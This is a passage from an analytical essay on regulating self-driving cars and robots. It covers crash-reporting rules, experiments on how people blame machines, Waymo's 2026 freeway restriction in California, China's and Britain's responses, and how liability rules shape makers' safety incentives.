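The suspension hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff the next month. Cruise later returned to some roads with human drivers but never resumed paid driverless rides. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars, so it might have closed even without the accident. As in Arizona, the suspension applied to one company, and Waymo continued to carry passengers on the same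 streets.

### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes that involved automated driving or more capable driver assistance. It needed no new law because it already had the power to demand information about possible defects. The order came three years after Herzberg's death and five years after Brown's, and a change of administration probably explains the timing better than any crash. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) had listed earlier recommendations that NHTSA had not yet acted on.

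A crash counted if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies could not escape the rule when the software handed over control at the last moment. Companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, injured a pedestrian or set off an air bag. Companies also had to report minor crashes every month for cars designed to drive themselves.

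NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and again in 2023, mostly to adjust details. A third amendment, in force from June 2025, relaxed the order. Companies now had five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if the damage was at least $1,000. A fall in the number of reports after mid-2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than a change in safety.

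The order does help investigators hear about crashes sooner. The NTSB sent its team to Florida more than two months after Brown died, because it learned of the crash only through NHTSA's investigation. Reports from many places can also reveal that one model keeps making the same mistake. And a duty to report gives the government something to enforce, as Cruise discovered. (Smith notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, 30 days after the crash.)

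The reports are much less useful for ranking manufacturers. In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, and 273 of those cars were Teslas. Tesla had many of these cars on the road, and they automatically sent it crash data, whereas other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. More than one company may report the same crash, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their description of what happened.

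The order's biggest gap is that it required companies to report crashes but not miles driven with the systems on, although the NTSB had asked for both in 2017. Where a company publishes its own mileage, as Waymo does, researchers can combine it with the crash reports to calculate a rate per mile.

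## How people judge injuries caused by machines

People may find a crash worse when a driverless car causes it than when a human driver does, even if the company proves that its cars crash less often per mile. If so, early accidents with robots and driverless cars could lead to stricter rules than the injuries alone would justify, and voters might be slow to accept looser ones. Psychologists have mostly tested this with vignettes, short descriptions of an accident that are identical except for who or what was in control. People tend to judge a machine more harshly, but the difference is often small, and when a human and a machine both make a mistake, people usually blame the human more.

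### The same crash with a different driver

Peng Liu and Yong Du showed 325 Chinese adults a simulated news report about a partly automated car that had killed a pedestrian. In one version the human driver caused the crash, and in the other the automated system did. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalyzed those answers and tried a new story on another 259 people in China. In the new story, another vehicle suddenly changes lanes. A supermarket chain's driver, or its driverless vehicle, swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10:

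| Story and question | Machine | Human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or system causes the crash: blame | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.27 |
| Same story: responsibility for the death | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.36 |
| Same story: negative feeling | 7.81 | 7.04 | 0.42 |
| Another vehicle triggers the crash: blame | 6.73 | 5.24 | 0.59 |
| Same story: responsibility for the death | 6.82 | 6.08 | 0.30 |
| Same story: negative feeling | 7.38 | 7.43 | −0.02 |

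Here *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A *d* of 0.27 means, roughly, that a randomly chosen reader of the machine version would assign more blame than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. For the second story, the figure is about 66 percent.

Liu and Du's participants also thought the victim of an automation-caused crash should get more compensation than the victim of a human-caused one. They rated the automation-caused crash as more severe, whether it injured or killed the victim, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021). This is odd in the case of a death, since the harm to the victim is the same in both crashes.

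The second story is relevant to the 2023 San Francisco crash, in which a human driver hit the woman first. César Hidalgo and his colleagues had earlier given Americans stories about pure bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of a car. Chu and colleagues report that participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful, less morally right and more intentional than the same action by a person.

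In both Chinese experiments, though, participants judged a lone driver in one version and "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together in the other. Some of the extra blame may arise because people find it easier to blame a company than a person. Neither experiment included a question about the supermarket.

Liu and Du thought that a crash by a machine upsets people more and that this leads them to assign more blame. The second story doesn't fit, because participants blamed the machine more without feeling any worse. They may instead have judged each driver by what they thought it should be good at. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed the driverless car more in five of six scenarios but blamed the human much more in the sixth. A follow-up experiment traced the exception to how far a human driver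 was more likely to have seen the incident coming. (The first experiment appears to be one that Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues had already reported, with 206 participants, so the two papers probably don't confirm each other.)

Expectations about rule-breaking may matter too. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) reports three experiments about drivers who used their discretion, for instance by straddling a solid line to let an ambulance pass. People blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for the same illegal maneuvers. For legal maneuvers, the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was.

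Judging machines more harshly may be reasonable. A software fault like Uber's affects every car in the fleet, while one driver's carelessness is weak evidence about other drivers, so a single crash by a machine can be a better reason to expect more crashes. This argument is much weaker when something other than the machine triggers the crash, and Chu and colleagues found the larger gap in blame in those cases.

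### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants stories about cars in which a human and a machine share control. In some, the machine drives and the human supervises, as with Tesla's Autopilot. In others, the human drives and the machine can step in. Each story ended with a pedestrian's death, and participants rated the human and the machine (or its maker) from 0 to 100.

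If only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one far more, and it made no reliable difference whether it was the human or the machine. If both had failed to avoid the pedestrian, the human got more of the blame in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
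| 3 | 389 online workers | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 people | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

In the second study, a car driving entirely by itself scored 75.6 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. When a human supervisor also failed, the car's score fell to 59.5, though the car had done the same thing.

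Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may underreact to faults in such cars. They expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate. They cite press coverage of the Tesla and Uber deaths, which focused on the inattentive humans, as evidence from outside the laboratory. But the Tesla death came before any of the studies and may have given the researchers the idea for the pattern. The Uber death came after they had run the first three studies, but it is a single case, and the operator really had been looking away from the road. The fifth study is also a weak basis for predicting lenient juries, because its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 points and the machine still scored about 66.

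These results can be reconciled with the harsher judgments of machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November 2026 study of mock jurors and generative AI, contrasts Awad's finding with one by Matija Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. Franklin compared a car driving itself with a person driving alone, whereas Awad asked people to divide the blame for one crash between two drivers who had both failed. A person can think a machine's error is worse than a human's and still be angrier at the supervisor who should have caught it.

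Other experiments fit this account. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully driverless cars and a great deal on manufacturers and the government. However, in the seven experiments of *Not in Control, but Liable?*, 2,668 participants held the occupants of a driverless car more responsible than passengers in a taxi.

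Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect juries to be hard on the makers of driverless cars, sometimes even when the car was not at fault. The prediction that juries will be lenient therefore applies, if at all, to driver assistance. Public pressure on manufacturers is probably weakest while a human still has to supervise the car, a task people do badly.

Robots in homes and workplaces could produce either reaction, depending on whether somebody was supposed to be watching. Some evidence suggests that people don't always single out the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, notes that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the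 person who got hurt. Something like this may have happened after the 1984 death in Michigan, when government researchers put the worker's behavior ahead of the gap in the railing.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

People set high safety standards for riding in a driverless car, but also for riding with a human driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) analyzed answers from 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11 percent were willing to ride in a driverless car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. In the third, participants on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent of American drivers, and a human driver for a ride-sharing company to be safer than 68 percent. Most of the demand for above-average safety therefore applies to human drivers too: of the 29 percentage points above the midpoint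 that people wanted from a driverless car, they wanted 18 from a human driver as well.

Part of the reason is that people overrate themselves. In the second study, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, and anyone who believes that would expect little benefit from a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. In the third study, the researchers told half the participants about this common error. Those participants rated themselves about 12 percentile points lower and were willing to accept a less safe human driver, but the level of safety they required of a driverless car hardly changed.

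The third study took place on May 22, 2018, two months after the death in Tempe, and the timing may have raised the figures. People's answers about a hypothetical car may also be a poor predictor of how they behave in a real one. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax quickly once they are riding in a self-driving car.

The high standard matters because delaying driverless cars until they meet it could lead to more deaths. RAND, a research organization, estimated that allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The estimate assumes that people would use them.

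Shariff and colleagues also suspect that advertising driverless cars as lifesavers makes the reaction to each death worse. They cite research by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on "betrayal aversion", a particular dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect people. Participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Some also preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. A company that sells a robot to keep workers out of danger might face the same reaction when the robot injures a worker.

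### Opinion before and after real crashes

The American Automobile Association has repeatedly asked people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) cites an early survey in which 78 percent said yes. That share had dropped to 63 percent by late 2017. It was 73 percent in April 2018, the month after the Tempe crash, and still 71 percent early the next year.

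If each poll reached about 1,000 people, a 10-point rise is too large to be chance, and most of it remained in early 2019. But a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after the Tempe crash, so the polls can't separate the effects of the two deaths. The rise reversed only two thirds of the previous fall, so it may have come from people who had recently become comfortable with the idea and then changed their minds back.

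National polls showed no such change after the San Francisco crash. The association found 68 percent of drivers afraid in early 2023 and 66 percent in early 2024, about three months after the robotaxi dragged the woman. Fear could have risen and fallen between the two polls, and people in San Francisco may have reacted more strongly than the country did. But California suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks of the crash, so officials evidently did not need a lasting change in national opinion to act.

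### Judges and legislators

Judges, who help make liability law, show a similar tendency. Researchers gave 967 judges, most of them American trial judges, one of two versions of a case in which a taxi hits a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fools either the driver's eyes or, in a driverless taxi, the sensors. The researchers told the judges that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

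In the first case, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges put 52 percent of the fault on the driverless taxi, compared with 43 percent on the taxi with a human driver. That modest gap mattered more because, in the states concerned, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. Of the judges who read about the driverless taxi, 67 percent would have awarded her some damages, compared with 51 percent of those who read about the human-driven one.

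In the second case, the taxi company had accepted liability, and the judges set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median was $100,000 for both, so the difference in averages came from the unusually high and low awards.

People's judgments about a vignette don't translate directly into statutes. A judge has to decide the case before the court, but a legislator can ignore an accident altogether. Legislators also face pressure from companies, unions and victims' families, which the vignettes leave out. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that real news reports contain more emotional detail than their vignettes and that commentators and community leaders help shape the public's response.

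Vignettes also give the human's crash and the machine's crash equal attention, unlike the news. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much coverage as Elaine Herzberg's. A half-point difference in blame on a ten-point scale is trivial compared with that difference in coverage. With that much coverage, a driverless car's crash could start an availability cascade even if people judged it exactly as they judge a human driver's.

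None of these experiments tests whether changes in public opinion lead governments to adopt new rules. After the Tempe crash, fear rose, and the Senate's self-driving bill failed later that year. The rise in fear may have contributed, but several senators had been blocking the bill before the crash. A better test would compare opinion in different states before and after the same crash, then check whether the states where fear rose most adopted stricter rules. It would also have to account for bills already drafted and for how much each state's economy depended on the industry.

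## Robotaxis and driver assistance from 2024 to 2026

When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company's cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver. Waymo, the Alphabet company that kept operating on the same streets, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026 and had published injury figures for over 270 million miles. That month, the state agency that had suspended Cruise's permits judged part of Waymo's service dangerous and barred its driverless cars from freeways, but let them keep operating on city streets.

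### How California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, and by the following spring its cars were driving into construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, lists 13 such events. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding another hazard.

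Waymo took its cars off freeways and issued a recall. Because it owns every car, it carried out the recall by sending out new software, which the whole driverless fleet had by June 29. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the wider return in late July.

The problem came back within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that workers could clear crash debris. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Another driver's video of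 the encounter spread widely. Three more Waymos entered closed lanes on November 9.

On November 11 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. A DMV spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order became public only on November 17. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* noted that the DMV gave no timeline.

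California has no authority over roads in other states, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) cites no order from another state. A company that runs the same software everywhere would struggle to explain why a fault that was an imminent hazard in San Francisco was acceptable in Phoenix.

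Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, both covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping driverless cars off freeways. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

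The freeway incidents are unusual in the history of accidents and regulation because nobody was hurt. The video had some features of a focusing event, but the DMV's stated reason for acting was that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones after the company applied a fix in June. That pattern is closer to what Kingdon calls an indicator. It helped that the DMV already had the power to act without waiting for a legislature.

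### Repairs that did not hold

The freeway problem was one of several that Waymo tried to solve by changing its software or limiting where its cars could go. Its filings describe two others, one involving school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and one involving floods (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's response | What happened next |
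|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too soon | New software, in place by November 17, 2025 | Most of the reported incidents came after that date |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not always stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure | Waymo suspended service in four southern cities during bad weather |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software, in place by June 29 | Eleven more incidents in October and November |
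| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips | Permanent fix still pending on November 30 |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | New software, in place by November 6 | Too early to tell |

NHTSA opened a formal query on November 6 into whether the school-bus recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that 2,895 cars were covered.

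A software recall can reach a whole fleet in two weeks, whereas a recall of privately owned cars depends on owners bringing them in. But checking that new software will recognize the next construction zone is much harder than checking that a mechanic has replaced a faulty part. In both the school-bus and freeway cases, regulators learned that the fix was inadequate when the cars made the same kind of mistake again. Requiring a company to pass an independent test before it resumes operating would address this, and California's order comes closer to that than the federal recall system does.

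### What the 82 percent figure measures

Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune. It also claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

The comparison works roughly as follows. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, its researchers take police crash records and mileage estimates from the places where Waymo operates, and leave out vehicles such as heavy trucks. They count every car involved in a crash, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars that both contributed to the total mileage. They then give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy city centers have more crashes per mile than suburbs. The reduction is:

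1 − (Waymo injury crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human-driven cars in injury crashes ÷ human miles)

The researchers also raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes that aren't reported to police, which NHTSA has estimated at about 32 percent. If police record 68 crashes in every 100, the true human rate is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded one. The adjustment is reasonable, but even without it Waymo's rate would be 0.18/0.68, or 26 percent, of the human rate, a reduction of 74 percent instead of 82.

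Waymo staff did most of this research, though they have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo employees also co-wrote a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which reached a similar result using different data. The study compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

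Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected that the miles driven are too few to establish a death rate, and this is still true. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would produce around three deaths. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo by the end of 2025, although other drivers appear to have set off both crashes. Two deaths in 270 million miles would give a 95 percent interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so Waymo could be far safer than average or about twice as dangerous. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and it would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious crashes had an ordinary death rate.

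Individual injuries raise the question of what a good driver would have done in the same place. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. It also said that, by its own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If so, the collision counts against Waymo in the crash statistics even though the car may have prevented a worse injury. An outside investigation is especially useful here because Waymo supplied both the data and the model of the human driver. Investigators can also examine whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

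These data are weak evidence about freeway safety, because public freeway rides had been available for only about six months when Waymo paused them in May and can have contributed only a small part of the 270 million miles. The average also doesn't show how risk differs between groups. A fleet could injure far fewer people overall and still be unusually dangerous to road workers, who are a tiny share of the people its cars encounter.

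The 24 incidents without an injury also don't show that entering a construction zone is safe. Even if each entry carried an independent 12 percent risk of an injury, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is weaker still because several cars entered the same zones on the same day, so the incidents were not really independent. Waymo's good injury record is therefore compatible with the DMV's decision.

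### Whether a freeway restriction is a milder suspension

California's permits make a partial ban fairly simple. A company has to declare its "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. Under rules the California DMV (2025) proposed, it would also have to certify that the cars can't drive themselves anywhere else. The freeway order effectively removed one type of road from Waymo's domain.

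Regulators can also expand what a company is allowed to do. In November 2025, the California DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, CBS News reported. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other robotaxi regulator, approved an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A rule that officials can tighten or loosen every few months is less likely to become locked in than a statute.

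The main advantage of a partial restriction is that a regulator can use it early. The DMV suspended Cruise's entire driverless business in California three weeks after a woman was seriously injured, but it restricted Waymo six days after an incident in which nobody was hurt. If its only option had been to shut down a service that gives half a million rides a week, the DMV might well have waited for an injury. Waymo also still earns money from its other rides, and it has an incentive to cooperate because the DMV could restrict those too.

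On freeways, though, the order is a complete ban with no end date, and the company has the burden of proof. The same order would amount to a suspension for a driverless trucking company that operates only on freeways. The severity of a partial restriction therefore depends on the business, and a regulator might hesitate longer before imposing one on a company that has no other operations.

It is also unclear whether the suspension reduces injuries. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that passengers will pay more because the cars have to take longer routes on local roads. Those roads have pedestrians, cyclists and intersections, and far more deaths per mile than American freeways. Other passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. Suspending freeway trips for a few months is probably justified to keep the cars away from road crews, but the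 justification weakens the longer the restriction lasts.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

China's best-known accident of this kind also happened at a construction zone. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was traveling at 116 kilometers an hour (72 miles an hour) on an expressway in Anhui province with driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed part of the road. By Xiaomi's account, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. She took over about a second later, and within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometers an hour and caught fire. Three university students died.

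As in Tempe, the design's safety depended on a person who had been watching a machine drive. But Vasquez was a paid test operator, while the SU7 was a consumer product, and Chinese carmakers had been advertising such systems as "smart driving".

On April 16 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" for systems that need a human driver, and to describe them as assistance. Companies also had to stop testing unfinished features on customers and release fewer software updates, some of which would need official approval first.

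The ministry responded 18 days after the crash. In February, a month before the crash, it and the market regulator had already issued a notice tightening control of software updates and of advertising for driver assistance. As in earlier cases, the accident added momentum to measures officials had already prepared.

California took much longer to deal with a similar problem. The DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with names such as "Autopilot". An administrative judge agreed in late 2025, and by February 2026, almost ten years after Joshua Brown's death, Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing in the state. Some of the difference is explained by Tesla's right to contest the accusation before a judge, whereas a Chinese carmaker had little prospect of refusing the ministry's request.

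The ministry then turned to binding technical standards, which take longer. In September 2025 it published a draft standard, proposed to start in 2027, that would require driver-assistance systems to pass set tests and to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The NTSB had asked in 2017 for a better way to check drivers' attention than detecting a hand on the wheel, but American regulators never made one compulsory. Another Chinese standard, published in February 2026, requires car doors to have handles that work mechanically, inside and out. It followed several fires in which rescuers or passengers reportedly could not open electrically operated doors.

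These measures probably make driver assistance safer, but there is little public evidence either way. China publishes much less than the United States about crashes involving these systems. The government remained open to automation after the crash. In December 2025 it approved the first two Chinese models in which drivers may hand over responsibility to the car, in slow traffic or on certain expressways.

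Chinese officials have responded to robotaxi failures similarly. In August 2025, a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing fell into a construction pit with a passenger inside, who was unhurt. On March 31, 2026, a system failure stopped around a hundred of the company's robotaxis in the streets of Wuhan, some with passengers inside. The government then reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for a time. Such a freeze limits how many people a fault can affect, but it doesn't affect the cars already on the road. It also penalizes competitors whose cars did not fail, which California has avoided by acting against one company at a time.

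### Britain's law of 2024

Britain passed its main law on driverless cars, the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024, without having had a famous accident of its own. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had spent more than three years on the subject before publishing their recommendations in 2022. They learned from the American crashes, but without pressure to act within weeks.

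Under the Act, the government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it meets a published statement of safety principles. Ministers must write those principles so that authorized cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." This standard is higher than the safety of an average driver and closer to what Shariff and colleagues' participants wanted.

The Act requires every authorized car to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offenses such as speeding or careless driving. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The American prosecution of Cruise, by contrast, relied on a general law against false reports. The Act also makes it an offense to market a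 car as self-driving if the government has not authorized it. China introduced much the same restriction after three deaths.

The Act's inspectors, who investigate without assigning blame, can enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. Ordinary car crashes are too numerous to investigate the way aviation accidents are, but the approach becomes practical with a few thousand automated cars running the same software, and one good investigation can lead to a correction in every car.

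It is too early to say whether the Act works, because the government planned to bring most of it into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before then. Nobody knows how ministers will use their powers after a serious crash. Most of the detail is in secondary rules, which ministers can change without a new Act. This makes the regime easier to correct than the Red Flag Act was, but a frightened government could also tighten it quickly.

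### Ticketing a car with no driver

California wrote its newest rules after many small failures. Its traffic laws let police ticket only drivers, so when officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket. The legislature had already passed a bill to fix this, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, and the DMV's detailed rules were approved on April 28, 2026.

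Police in California can now cite a company for traffic violations by its autonomous cars. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can mark off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A company could have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars don't comply.

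The Teamsters, the union that represents many professional drivers, opposed the bill. Wheelfront reports that the union said the bill moved California "backwards" by replacing real enforcement with paperwork. In *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" and that what happens as a result of the citations matters more. Citations could be a valuable record because fifty tickets for the same maneuver probably point to one software fault, and the regulator could receive them before anyone is hurt.

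The two-minute rule works better for a fire or a flooded street than for the incident on Interstate 280. A car going 60 miles an hour covers two miles in two minutes. Officers slowing traffic on a freeway need the car to recognize a patrol car within seconds, which requires better software.

### Federal law at the end of 2026

In 2026, NHTSA acted against Waymo using powers it already had, mainly the 1966 recall law. A manufacturer has to report and fix a safety defect, but it does not need federal approval of its driving software before it puts a car on the road. California does require a permit, so the state could stop freeway rides within a week, while NHTSA was still asking whether an earlier repair had worked.

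House Republicans revived the SELF DRIVE Act in a new version that a subcommittee took up in early 2026. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, which goes further than the safety reports the NTSB asked for after Elaine Herzberg's death. It would also raise the number of cars a manufacturer can sell each year without meeting every existing standard from 2,500 to 90,000, which matters most for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. Democrats in Congress have proposed separate bills to write the crash-reporting order into law and add the miles driven, the figure missing from it since 2021. (Other proposals, mostly in the states, would require a human driver on board.)

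The hardest dispute, as in 2017, is over how much power to leave to the states. Manufacturers want one national standard so that they don't have to satisfy fifty regulators, and they have a reasonable case for a car's design. But a broad ban on state performance rules could have prevented California's order of November 11, or at least given Waymo grounds to challenge it in court. Until a federal agency can restrict a fleet's operations as quickly as a state can, taking that power from the states would leave a gap in oversight. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

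## Who pays when a robot injures someone

Liability law decides who pays when a machine injures someone, and it may also affect how safely makers design the next one. A recall can get a dangerous machine repaired, but it doesn't compensate people already hurt. Suppose a humanoid robot stocking shelves in a shop turns around with a crate and knocks over a customer, whose treatment, lost wages and pain come to $200,000.

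### One injury under three rules

Under negligence, the customer has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The shop may have ignored an alert about a dirty camera, or the maker may have barely tested the robot around people. If everyone took reasonable care, she bears the loss herself.

Under strict liability, an injured person needs to show only that the robot caused her injury. Few product laws go that far. What lawyers call strict product liability usually still requires a defect, and Casey (2019) points out in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that proving a defective design comes down to proving fault. Florida courts, for example, consider a product defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

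The third approach makes an insurer pay the victim first and settle who was at fault afterwards. Britain adopted it for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, usually including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then sue the manufacturer or anyone else who was responsible. The insurer can pay less to a victim who was partly to blame, and the policy can deny compensation to an insured person who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

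The shop customer could not claim under the British law, because it covers only vehicles, but a government could require similar insurance for humanoids. No car had yet qualified under the 2018 act when Parliament passed its broader law on automated vehicles in 2024, so there was no record of how readily insurers would sue manufacturers.

### What a sensor is worth to the maker

Suppose the maker could add a $400 sensor that detects people behind the robot. It would cut the chance of a $200,000 injury over the robot's life from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. The expected harm it prevents is:

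(0.004 − 0.001) × $200,000 = $600

The sensor is therefore worth fitting. A maker who pays for every injury will fit it, because spending $400 on the sensor saves $600 in injury costs. But some victims never sue and others can't prove their case. If the maker expects to pay for only half of the injuries, fitting the sensor would save it only $300, so it leaves the sensor out. Across 100,000 robots, that decision leaves the company $10 million better off and causes 300 more injuries, which cost $60 million. The maker has a financial reason to fit the sensor only if it expects to pay for more than two thirds of the injuries.

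Under negligence, by contrast, a court that knows the sensor costs $400 and prevents $600 of harm should find a maker careless for leaving it out. American lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in 1947. A maker who omits the sensor then faces claims for every injury, an expected $800 per robot, while a maker who fits it owes nothing. Fitting the sensor is cheaper for the maker if victims can prove carelessness more than half the time.

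Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive than strict liability to take a precaution that courts know about. But once the maker has fitted the sensor, it gains nothing under negligence by looking for improvements that no court would think to require. Under strict liability, the remaining injuries still cost it $200 per robot, so a $50 software change that halved them would pay for itself. With a machine as new as a humanoid, probably only the maker could discover many of the best precautions.

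When an insurer pays first, the maker's incentive to build safer robots depends on how often the insurer recovers the money from the maker. An insurer with a thousand similar claims can spot a pattern and afford experts, so it should win more often than a single customer would. But it might find it easier to raise the shop's premium than to sue. In that case, injuries would cost the maker money only if shops switched to safer robots.

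If robot makers pay for only half of the injuries they should pay for, they have too little incentive to prevent them. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases that victims win. This is the economic argument for punitive damages, although courts usually award them to punish outrageous conduct.

### Proving fault when behavior is learned

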